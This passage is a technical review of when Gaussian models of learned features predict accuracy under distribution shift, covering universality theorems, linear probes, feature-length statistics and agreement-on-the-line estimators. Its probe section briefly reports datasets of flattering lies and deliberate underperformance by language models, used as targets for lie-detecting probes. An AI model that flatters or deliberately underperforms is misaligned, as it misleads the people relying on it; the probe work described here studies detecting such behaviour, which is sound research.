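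The central limit theorem gives a reason to expect bell curves, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian if no single term contributes much of the variance. For example, if a hundred independent features each take the values +1 and −1 at random, their equally weighted sum is nearly Gaussian, but if the weights are changed so that one feature contributes 90% of the variance, the sum has two humps. Features in a real network depend on each other, but a result associated with Persi Diaconis and David Freedman allows for some dependence. Under fairly mild conditions, high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian along most directions even when their joint distribution is not Gaussian.

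However, trained weights do not point in a typical direction. Training moves them toward directions in which the classes differ, and a few unusual features may dominate those directions.

### Replacing the training data with Gaussian data

The formula requires the weights as input. Researchers use universality theorems to predict which weights training will produce. These theorems show that a model trained on non-Gaussian data has the same test error as one trained on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances, in the limit where the numbers of examples and coordinates both grow.

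*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) reviews the condition behind many of these theorems. Let g be a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance as the input x. For every weight vector θ that training might plausibly return, θᵀx must have nearly the same distribution as θᵀg. In classification, this must hold within each class.

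A common proof replaces the training examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time. With n examples there are n replacements, so the total effect vanishes if each changes the error by much less than 1/n. A single example has little influence on a model fitted to many, and it affects the fit largely through its score θᵀx, which the condition makes nearly Gaussian.

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists several settings in which mathematicians have proved universality. One is the random-feature model described earlier, when the numbers of examples, features and input coordinates grow in proportion. The paper also cites numerical studies in which Gaussian replacements accurately predicted the errors of models fitted to real data and to the features of trained networks.

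However, the condition nearly assumes the conclusion. It concerns the trained weights, so nobody can verify it from the data distribution alone. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of a theorem by Montanari and Saeed in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. The theorem's assumption looks mild but amounts to a central limit theorem for the score. They also distinguish between the test error matching its Gaussian prediction and the score itself being Gaussian, which the literature often conflates.

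In linear regression with squared error, the error can match that of the Gaussian model even when the score is not Gaussian, because the average of (y − θᵀx)² depends only on means, variances and covariances. Classification accuracy is also sensitive to the shape of the score's distribution, because it depends on how much of that distribution lies beyond the threshold.

Most of these theorems also assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) extends universality to regression on pooled data from a source and a target whose labelling rules differ. Mai and Liao's results on classifiers allow any test distribution, but replace only the training data with Gaussian data. Calculating accuracy after a shift therefore still requires knowing that the classifier's scores on the shifted inputs are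 Gaussian.

### Probes tested on new data

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) checked this last requirement in language models. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal features. Probes often work well on their training data but fail on closely related data, so researchers want to know which ones will transfer.

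In their main experiments, Ying and colleagues took features from layer 33 of the language model Llama-3.3-70B and averaged them over the words of each response. Of the 24 datasets, ten concerned truthfulness, including factual and ethical statements, flattering lies and deliberate underperformance. Six concerned gender, and eight were standard language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. They trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the others of the same kind.

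They measured performance by AUROC, another name for the AUC defined earlier. Their signal-to-noise ratio uses the gap between the two class means instead of the distance from one mean to the boundary:

SNR = θᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(θᵀΣθ),

where Σ is the average of the two within-class covariances. With equal spreads and a boundary halfway between the means, this is twice the ratio used so far.

To derive the AUROC, subtract the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one. If both scores are Gaussian, the difference is Gaussian with mean θᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) and variance 2θᵀΣθ, because independent variances add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

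AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2).

An SNR of 2 gives an AUROC of 92.1%, and an accuracy of 84.1% with the best threshold. In the experiments, the measured points mostly lay on the predicted curve of AUROC against SNR, which has no adjustable parameters. The means and covariances came from one half of the new dataset and the measured AUROC from the other.

This is good evidence that the formula still works on shifted data once the new means and covariances are known, but it does not test any assumption about how they change. It also does not measure the accuracy lost to a shared translation, which does not change AUROC.

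#### A cosine weighted by the covariance

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights. This treats all directions alike, although a difference between the weights has no effect in a direction where the data hardly vary. Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu · vᵀCv),

where C is the covariance of the whole new dataset, with both classes together. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Suppose two independent features have variances 9 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0, but the scores have a correlation of 0.8.

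For each pair of datasets, u is the probe trained on the old data and v is a reference probe trained on half of the new data. Ying and colleagues found that the MCS predicted the AUROC of the old probe almost linearly:

| Model and datasets | R² with MCS | R² with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
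| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, including other layers of the largest model. When the researchers dropped the correlations between features and kept only each feature's own variance, R² on the language tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

The explanation starts from the best possible reference probe, which points along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). If s is the old probe's SNR on the new data and z is the reference probe's, then

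MCS = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)).

When z is large, this approaches s/√(4 + s²), because the scores of a nearly perfect reference probe almost reproduce the labels. The MCS then becomes the correlation between the old probe's scores and the true labels. This half of the argument uses only means and covariances.

Both the AUROC and the MCS are S-shaped functions of s, and the two curves bend at similar rates. Plotting one against the other therefore gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.56, at the centre:

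| s | MCS, large z | AUROC | Line with slope 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 99.8% | 100.5% |

The theory also predicts four situations in which the straight line should break down, and Ying and colleagues confirmed each one:

| Change | Why the line breaks down | R² |
|---|---|---|
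| Use the within-class covariance for C | MCS becomes s/z, which does not bend with the AUROC | 0.83 |
| Use the difference of class means as the reference probe | It is not the best direction | 0.79 |
| Mix tasks whose best SNR is between 0.1 and 2 | Each task has a line with its own slope | 0.67 |
| Make one class rare, down to 0.4% of examples | The covariance changes but the AUROC does not | 0.84 |

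The results in the top two rows come from language-model features and the others from simulated data.

In the real datasets, z was always above 20 and often in the hundreds. An SNR of 20 would mean almost no errors, which is hard to believe for tasks such as detecting lies. The researchers calculated z on the same examples that define the reference direction. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 features per layer, and each of these halves has fewer examples than that. With more features than examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups perfectly, so the true values of z are probably much smaller.

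This changes how the fit should be interpreted, though it doesn't invalidate it. If the reference probe reproduces the labels on its half of the data, the MCS is close to the correlation between the old probe's scores and those labels. The fit then amounts to measuring the old probe's performance on one half of the new data and using that to predict its performance on the other half, so an R² near 1 is less surprising.

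The method needs labelled OOD data for the reference probe, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who has those labels could measure the AUROC directly, so the MCS is more useful for understanding why two probes behave alike than for reducing the need for labelled data.

A straight line also doesn't prove that the scores are Gaussian, since the line remained almost as straight in simulations with deliberately non-Gaussian scores. Direct checks on the language models were fairly reassuring, with skewness within ±0.5 in 73% of cases and excess kurtosis within ±1 in 79% (both are 0 for a Gaussian). Many of the exceptions came from the dataset of flattering lies.

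### Proofs that the replacement can fail

In Mai and Liao's model, each input is a combination of independent factors. A few informative factors have the form y·s + e, where y is the label, s is the signal strength and e is noise with variance 1. The rest are pure noise. Mai and Liao prove that, in high dimensions, training and test errors match those of the equivalent Gaussian data if and only if e is Gaussian in every informative factor, so the pure-noise factors need not be Gaussian.

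The noise factors can have any distribution whose tails are not too heavy. A classifier gives each of them a small weight, so the sum of their contributions is approximately Gaussian. It gives an informative factor a large weight, so the score's distribution still reflects the shape of that factor's distribution. The central limit theorem therefore does not apply in the direction that matters most for accuracy.

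Consider a class with two equally common subtypes, such as two breeds of dog, so that e is +1 for one and −1 for the other. Let the signal be √2, and let the rest of the score add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3. Then suppose a shift weakens the signal to 0.9:

| | Before the shift | After the shift | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prediction from the same mean and variance | 91.2% | 80.6% | 10.6 |
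| True accuracy | 95.8% | 68.5% | 27.3 |

Before the shift, both subtypes are on the correct side of the boundary. The shift moves most of the harder subtype across it, so the classifier gets only 37% of that subtype right. The Gaussian curve spreads the errors smoothly and misses this sudden loss. A Gaussian model that is roughly right about ID accuracy can therefore be badly wrong about the effect of a shift.

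The training loss also matters. With squared loss, the weights depend on the data only through means and covariances, so Gaussian training data with the same means and covariances would give an equally good classifier for any test set. This simplifies the theory but can reduce accuracy, because the classifier cannot adapt to the shape of the informative factors' distributions. In Mai and Liao's simulation with a two-valued informative factor, logistic loss beat squared loss even with the best penalty for each, but it did not on the equivalent Gaussian data.

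Wen and colleagues found that universality can fail in random-feature models even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. Universality holds when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion to the input dimension d. They let both grow as d² instead, which gives the model enough capacity to learn quadratic functions of the input.

If the label depends on the square of a single weighted sum of the inputs, the model learns that square, so its predictions contain a squared Gaussian, which is lopsided. If the label depends on many such squares, each with a small weight, their sum is nearly Gaussian, and replacing the features with Gaussian data works. For labels that depend on only a few directions, Wen and colleagues show that the Gaussian prediction fails unless both the training loss and the test loss are squared errors. Classification accuracy is not a squared error, so the Gaussian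 prediction fails for it.

Their remedy is to model the data exactly along the few directions that determine the label and replace everything else with Gaussian noise. The corrected model gives the right training and test errors for a large class of labels and losses.

Yaakoubi and colleagues reach a similar description for a much wider range of data. If θ̄ is the average of the weights over possible training sets, the score of a new input behaves like

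θ̄ᵀx + a·(standard Gaussian noise),

where a measures how much the weights vary between training sets. The noise is Gaussian whatever the data look like, so the whole score is Gaussian exactly when θ̄ᵀx is. Their derivation depends on a conjecture that extends a known theorem from Gaussian to other data, so it is not a complete proof. On MNIST digits, however, they show the failure directly: predictions that assumed Gaussian scores did not match the measured test performance.

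These results do not rule out Gaussian models of deep networks, but they show that one only has to check the distribution of the score within each class, before and after the shift. Ying and colleagues found that this distribution was close to Gaussian in most cases for their probes. It is less likely to be close to Gaussian when a class has distinct subtypes.

### Normal coordinates and abnormal lengths

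Studies that test features for normality seem to disagree. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026) examined the features of ResNet-18 on images and of DistilBERT, a small language model, on text. It found moderate but not extreme departures from a Gaussian within classes. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) tested 64 features of satellite images separately for two classes and rejected normality in almost every case.

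Sample size explains much of this. The satellite tests used 5,000 or 50,000 pixels each, enough to detect departures from normality too small to affect a classifier, and the study warns that rejecting normality does not make linear classifiers inappropriate. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) makes the same objection to Mardia's test, which combines skewness and kurtosis over all coordinates, and instead draws Gaussian ellipses over a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the features. This is a weak check because t-SNE distorts shapes and distances.

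Small samples, by contrast, can hide departures from normality. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, tested each coordinate of the CLIP features of 5,000 photographs for normality. In groups of 250 photographs, 98.7% of the tests were passed. When all 5,000 were tested together, only 26.4% of the coordinates passed, compared with 96.4% for truly Gaussian data.

They also tested how much the lengths of the feature vectors vary, which no single coordinate reveals. They first whitened the features, which removes correlations and gives every direction variance 1. After whitening, a Gaussian vector with 768 coordinates has a length of about 27.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, because the squares of so many independent coordinates average out. The whitened lengths of real features varied about six times as much as those of a Gaussian sample processed in the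 same way. Across six image encoders, the factor ranged from 5.9 to 7.6.

Ahnouch and Elaachak trace this to a scale that differs from image to image. Suppose each image multiplies the variance of its features in m directions by its own factor S, which has mean 1 and variance V. Each coordinate then has an excess kurtosis of 3V, while the variance of the squared length grows by a factor of

1 + V(1 + m/2).

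With V = 0.1 and m = 600, the excess kurtosis is 0.3, which a small test would miss, but the lengths vary between five and six times as much as they would for Gaussian data. This is because a slight change of scale that is hard to see in one coordinate becomes obvious when hundreds of coordinates share it. They pooled all the photographs instead of separating them by class, so some of the spread may come from differences between kinds of image.

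Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied a popular detector of OOD inputs that fits a Gaussian to each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and flags any input too far from every class mean. For SwinV2-B, an image model with 1,024 features, they drew samples from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real feature vectors. The real lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them, and had heavy tails. The covariances also differed between classes.

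A vision transformer trained with a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularisation fitted the assumptions much better. When both detectors accepted 95% of ID images, its detector wrongly accepted 31.3% of OOD images, compared with 58.2% for SwinV2-B. Yet SwinV2-B classified ImageNet more accurately, at 87.1% compared with 84.5%. Whether features look Gaussian therefore depends on the network, and a network can be accurate without Gaussian features.

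Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, which improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. Ahnouch and Elaachak argue that this does not remove the scale they found, because that scale affects the directions of the feature vectors as well as their lengths. In their tests, normalising raised the detector's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.954 in one case but lowered it from 0.895 to 0.853 in another. They think normalising helps mainly when the ID and OOD features differ in average length.

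#### What abnormal lengths do to accuracy

Unequal feature-vector lengths harm a detector more than a classifier. Multiplying a feature vector by a positive number multiplies wₖᵀh by the same number for every class, so the predicted label can change only because of the constants bₖ. But a detector that relies on a Gaussian threshold can flag far more inputs than intended. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's data, a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary photographs would have flagged 31%.

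Accuracy does change if the scale multiplies only the noise. Suppose half the inputs have 68% of the average noise variance and the other half have 132%, which corresponds to V = 0.1. A classifier with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 then misclassifies 2.4% of inputs instead of 2.3%. At a ratio of 4, the error rate rises about fourfold, from 0.003% to 0.012%. The Gaussian formula is thus quite accurate for a mediocre classifier but unreliable for an excellent one, because an excellent classifier's few errors come from the far tail of the noise distribution.

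### Features trained to be Gaussian

One can train features to be Gaussian. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) froze a version of CLIP hardened against adversarial examples and added a few layers that produce 128 features. The training objective rewarded features that separate the classes and have equal variance in every direction within each class. For ImageNet, it also penalised departures from a Gaussian shape.

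Every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet then passed Mardia's test. This is consistent with Müller and Hein's results, because they studied features that had not been trained for this purpose. The perfect score is a little suspicious, because at the usual 5% significance level about 50 of ImageNet's thousand classes should fail by chance even if all are exactly Gaussian. The test may have been too lenient to detect many departures from a Gaussian.

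Emmanouilidis and colleagues do not need an exact fit, however. Their classifier assigns each feature vector to the most probable Gaussian and calculates how far an adversary would have to move the input to change the label. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and provably still gets right after any change up to a given length. If ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real features from the fitted Gaussians, a standard measure of mismatch, then

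certified accuracy on real features ≥ certified accuracy on the Gaussians − √(ε/2).

The proof uses the total variation distance introduced at the start, which is at most √(ε/2), so the share of inputs with a certified label can differ by at most that much. The same step works for ordinary accuracy if ε covers features and labels together.

A divergence of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and one of 0.02 by at most 10. Small mismatches add up in high dimensions. If each of 128 independent features has a divergence of only 0.001, the total is 0.128 and the bound allows a loss of 25 points. The bound is therefore useful only when the fit is very close, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

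On CIFAR-10, the classifier labeled 90.1% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 78.2% against changes of length 0.5. These results measure robustness to an adversary who alters individual images, not to a new distribution. Using the bound after a distribution shift would require measuring ε again on the shifted features, because the added layers learned to make only the training distribution Gaussian.

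## Estimating the accuracy loss without labels

A hospital that installs a tumour classifier has plenty of new slides but usually no labels for them. If the linear trend holds, it converts the classifier's ID accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on those slides, but fitting the trend itself takes labelled OOD data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a substitute that needs no OOD labels. They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts and measured how often each pair gave the same prediction. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, the agreements of the pairs also lay on a line, and the two lines nearly coincided (all on probit axes):

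| New data | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement line: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
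| Wildlife cameras | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

The agreement and accuracy trends are both weak in the last two rows, so a developer can treat a weak agreement trend as a warning that the accuracy trend is weak too.

There is no obvious reason for the agreement and accuracy lines to match. If one network in a pair were perfect, its agreement with the other would equal the other's accuracy, which would explain the match, but pairs of weak networks also lie on the line. Random forests, nearest neighbours and linear classifiers on raw pixels often had straight agreement trends too, but with a different slope from their accuracy trends. Baek and colleagues concluded that the match was specific to neural networks, but later work contradicted this conclusion.

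### From agreement to an accuracy estimate

The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect several networks for the same task, some labelled ID data that they did not train on, and some unlabelled OOD inputs.
2. Measure each network's ID accuracy, and each pair's agreement on both sets of inputs.
3. Take the probit of every agreement and fit a line, OOD agreement = a · (ID agreement) + b.
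4. Check that the points lie close to the line.
5. Estimate each network's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · (ID probit) + b).

A network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has an ID probit of 0.84. The agreement line in the table gives an OOD probit of 0.54, or 70.7% accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the true accuracy line gives 68.7%.

ALine-D also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others on the new data. If the accuracy and agreement lines are the same, subtracting one equation from the other removes b, which leaves one equation per pair:

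average OOD accuracy probit of the pair = OOD agreement probit + a · (average ID accuracy probit − ID agreement probit).

Three networks give three equations for three unknown accuracies. With more networks, there are more equations than unknowns, and least squares gives the accuracies that best fit the equations.

Most rival methods rely on confidence. Thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the threshold that a share of ID inputs equal to the ID accuracy exceeds, then reports the share of OOD inputs above the same threshold. Another method subtracts the drop in mean confidence from the ID accuracy. In the two-cloud model, both go wrong when the spread doubles and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 84.1%, because they estimate about 95% and 96%. Agreement depends only on the predicted labels, so overconfidence by itself doesn't affect it. A third rival uses a pair's OOD agreement directly as an estimate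 of its average accuracy. The mean errors, in percentage points, were:

| New data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Drop in confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
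| Wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

ALine-D estimates accuracy slightly better than ATC on the first four datasets, and ATC does better on ImageNet-V2, but ATC tends to fail for networks with low OOD accuracy. On the wildlife photographs, plain average confidence does slightly better than either, with an error of 4.46 points.

A developer with only one network can save copies of it during training and use them as the collection. The resulting estimates were off by 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

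### Matching slopes in random-feature regression

In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in the random-feature regression that Tripuraneni and colleagues had analysed, again with Gaussian inputs whose covariance changes. Since the models output numbers, they measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions.

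Suppose two models are trained on the same data without a penalty on large weights, but have different random features, and each has more features than training examples. As the number of features varies, their OOD disagreement is an exact linear function of their ID disagreement. The line relating OOD test error to ID test error has the same slope but can have a different intercept.

The earlier formula, test error = E∞ + n/(p − n) · A · B, shows why. As the number of features p grows, the two models converge to the same predictions and their disagreement goes to zero on any data, so the disagreement line passes through the origin. But the test errors approach E∞, which is above zero. In the earlier example, A · B was 0.2 on ID data and 0.5 on OOD data, and E∞ was 0.3 and 0.6. Both lines have a slope of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, but the error line has an intercept of 0.6 − 2.5 · 0.3 = −0.15. A model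 with an ID error of 0.50 therefore has an OOD error of 1.10, while using the disagreement line would give 1.25.

The result also depends on what the two models share. If they use different data and different features, the disagreements still follow a line of the same slope, but its intercept is generally not zero. If they share features but not data, the disagreements do not follow a line. The linear relations are only approximate with a ridge penalty, and they disappear when there are fewer features than examples.

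Lee and colleagues also fitted random-feature models to CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 and a small version of ImageNet. Disagreement followed a line on all three shifts, although the images are not Gaussian, but the test errors did not follow a clear line on the last two. They attribute this to a change in the labelling rule, which disagreement does not reflect because it is computed without labels. A linear trend in agreement therefore does not prove that accuracy also follows one, even though the two occurred together in the 2022 experiments with deep networks.

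### Agreement between two Gaussian classifiers

In 2025, Baek and colleagues reproduced the full pattern, including the intercept, with linear classifiers in the two-cloud model. Besides the usual mean shift (with Δ perpendicular to μ) and change of scale, they allowed the covariance to change shape, so the variance could change by different factors in different directions.

Their classifiers imitate different amounts of training. Each has weights

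w = a·w* + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1,

where w* is the best ID direction and ε is a random direction perpendicular to it. At a = 0 the classifier guesses, and at a = 1 it is optimal. Logistic regression trained from random starting weights produced similar trends in their simulations.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the signal-to-noise ratios of two classifiers, so that their accuracies are Φ(r₁) and Φ(r₂). Within a class, their scores are two Gaussians with correlation

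ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

With only two classes, the classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Write Φ₂(s, t; ρ) for the probability that two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ fall below s and t respectively. Then

agreement = Φ₂(r₁, r₂; ρ) + Φ₂(−r₁, −r₂; ρ).

A pure scale shift multiplies both ratios by m = α/γ and leaves ρ unchanged, so the accuracies follow their line exactly. Agreement may not follow its line exactly, because it is a sum of two-dimensional probabilities, which the probit does not invert as it does Φ.

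The failure is easiest to see with two classifiers at chance level, where r₁ = r₂ = 0 and the formula reduces to

agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Two classifiers with 50% accuracy and ρ = 0.5 agree on 66.7% of inputs, a probit of 0.43. The probit of their accuracy is zero, so a scale shift, which multiplies it by m, leaves their accuracy at 50% and their agreement at 66.7%. Their accuracies therefore stay exactly on the accuracy line, but their agreement is above it, because for m = 0.6 the line predicts an agreement probit of 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26, or 60.2% agreement.

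For better classifiers, the match requires a moderate similarity. Take two with 84.1% accuracy, which the same shift lowers to 72.6%:

| ρ | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 72.7% | 69.9% |

Here the line is accurate to within 0.05 probit units for ρ between about 0.18 and 0.43. Baek and colleagues fitted a simple formula for such ranges, but it gives 0.00 to 0.34 here, which is too low. Their more detailed fit is centred on 0.29 and is more accurate. For larger shifts, the range of ρ over which the line is this accurate narrows and moves towards zero.

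#### Why the similarity is often about right

If the covariance is isotropic, the correlation between two of their classifiers is

ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ · ε₁ᵀε₂.

In high dimensions the two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero. Each a equals the classifier's ratio divided by the best possible ratio R, so ρ is about r₁r₂/R². Baek and colleagues use R = 2 in their simulations, so two classifiers with 84.1% accuracy have ρ near 0.25, close to the middle row of the table. In 500 dimensions, the second term changes ρ by less than 0.1 in at least 95% of pairs.

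The mechanism fails if a few directions contain most of the variance. Suppose the k-th of 500 coordinates has a variance proportional to 1/k². The first few coordinates then determine most of each score, so even two random classifiers typically have a correlation, positive or negative, of about 0.5 in absolute value. The agreements scatter around the line, although the accuracies stay exactly on it.

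This prediction held fairly well on real features. Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 19 corruptions. On most corruptions, accuracy and agreement both followed tight linear trends, with an R² of 0.99 for both under fog. On six corruptions, mostly types of noise, agreement was noticeably less linear than accuracy. Gaussian noise was the worst, with an R² of 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. The features of these six had covariances more concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires, but the corruptions with the weakest agreement trends were also the largest shifts. Because concentration and shift size were correlated, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

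A developer who relied on the agreement check would reject a usable accuracy line in such cases. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and Baek and colleagues prove a partial guarantee against it. Suppose the accuracy line passes through the best classifier and through chance, and the classifier furthest from it lies a distance δ below. The resulting displacement of some pair's agreement from the same line is then at least

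[2Φ(m√(R² − r²)) − 1] · δ,

where r is the ratio of the misplaced classifier. With R = 2, r = 1 and m = 0.6, a classifier 0.3 below the accuracy line displaces an agreement by at least 0.21.

The guarantee covers only one of the three parts of the total error in agreement. The other two come from the scale shift and from a change in ρ, and could partly cancel the first. The guarantee also measures agreement against the accuracy line, which a developer without labels doesn't know. If the two clouds trade places, every pair of classifiers agrees as often as before, so the agreements lie on a perfect line of slope 1, while the accuracies follow a line of slope −1. ALine would then estimate no loss for a classifier whose accuracy had fallen from 97.7% to 2.3%.

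### Adapting the networks before estimating

When a shift is too complicated for either line to hold, adapting the networks can simplify it. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied seven adaptation methods that use unlabelled test data, including the re-estimation of batch normalisation described earlier. They compared the last-layer features of clean CIFAR-10 images with those of noisy ones. Re-estimation raised the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy class means from 0.69 to 0.99, and between the covariances from 0.75 to 0.97.

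After adaptation, the shift in these features was therefore close to a pure change of scale, the case in which the accuracy line is exact. The Gaussian formula α/γ predicted a slope of 0.751, and the measured slope was 0.758. This agreement is unusually direct support for the theory in deep networks because α and γ came from the features rather than from a fit to the accuracies.

Adaptation also improved the accuracy estimates. ALine's error on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise fell from 10.76 points to 2.34. On Camelyon17, ALine-D's error fell from 13.46 points to 2.27 with TENT, which also adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. Adaptation helped much less on ImageNet-C, where simple re-estimation slightly raised ALine-D's error, from 5.95 points to 6.09.

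Networks can lose a lot of accuracy even when the trend is tighter. On one ImageNet-C noise corruption, adapted networks followed a near-perfect line but lost about 40 points. Networks without batch normalisation benefited less consistently, which limits the method for many current models.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may be too alike for agreement to be informative. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried three ways to make the copies differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of the training data, and different subsets of the data. The errors of ALine-D, as a percentage of the true score, were:

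| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10-C | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Order of the data | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Subset of the data | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

Copies with the same starting weights agreed almost as often on OOD data as on ID data, so the agreement line ran too close to the diagonal and made the models look more robust than they were. Saxena and colleagues offer no theory for this, but the 2025 Gaussian model may explain it. If two lightly trained classifiers start from the same random direction ε, then ε₁ᵀε₂ = 1 and ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. When their accuracies are equal, ρ is 1 and they agree on every input, before and after any shift. With separate starting weights, the random directions are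 nearly perpendicular, as the match requires.

Starting from different pretrained models also worked for language tasks. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 lay on the same accuracy line for question answering, and the agreement between them followed it closely. In a collection of models with different starting weights and base models, ALine-D's error for questions about Amazon reviews was 3.61%, compared with 24.35% for ATC. ATC was better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 3.02% compared with 8.44% for ALine-D.

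These comparisons exclude shifts on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, so they measure how well the method works after a developer has applied that filter. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. Saxena and colleagues did not test long-form writing, which is now a major use of language models.

### When to trust the estimate

An independent comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found less favourable results on natural shifts. It tested ten estimators on 29 OOD datasets and measured how well each ranked the networks by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is perfect, and a negative one means it tends to be reversed. The agreement method scored above 0.7 on 20 datasets, more than any other estimator. It scored 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, but −0.637 on Camelyon17 and −0.530 on CheXpert, a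 set of chest X-rays. The CheXpert test covers only the group that networks handle worst.

A negative correlation means that networks with higher estimates were often less accurate. A shared translation could cause this. For example, two classifiers with 97.7% accuracy and independent errors agree on 95.6% of ID inputs. If a new stain shifts both classes four standard deviations in the same direction relative to each classifier's boundary, both classifiers give nearly every input the same label. Their agreement rises to 97.8% while their accuracy falls to 51.1%. The symmetric Gaussian theory does not cover this case.

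The developer can check for this by counting the predicted labels. One rival method in *ODP-Bench* compares the predicted class proportions with those in the ID data, and its rank correlation on Camelyon17 was 0.796. That fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it. The same method scored −0.960 on Waterbirds, where the test set contains only one class. A change in the predicted proportions is therefore informative only if the true proportions have stayed roughly the same.

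Misleading features cause a similar problem because they lead many networks to the same wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that most estimators failed when the test set contained only the group for which such a feature points to the wrong class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises methods that rely only on the evaluated model's outputs, including agreement-based ones, and also uses evidence from a separate, robust foundation model.

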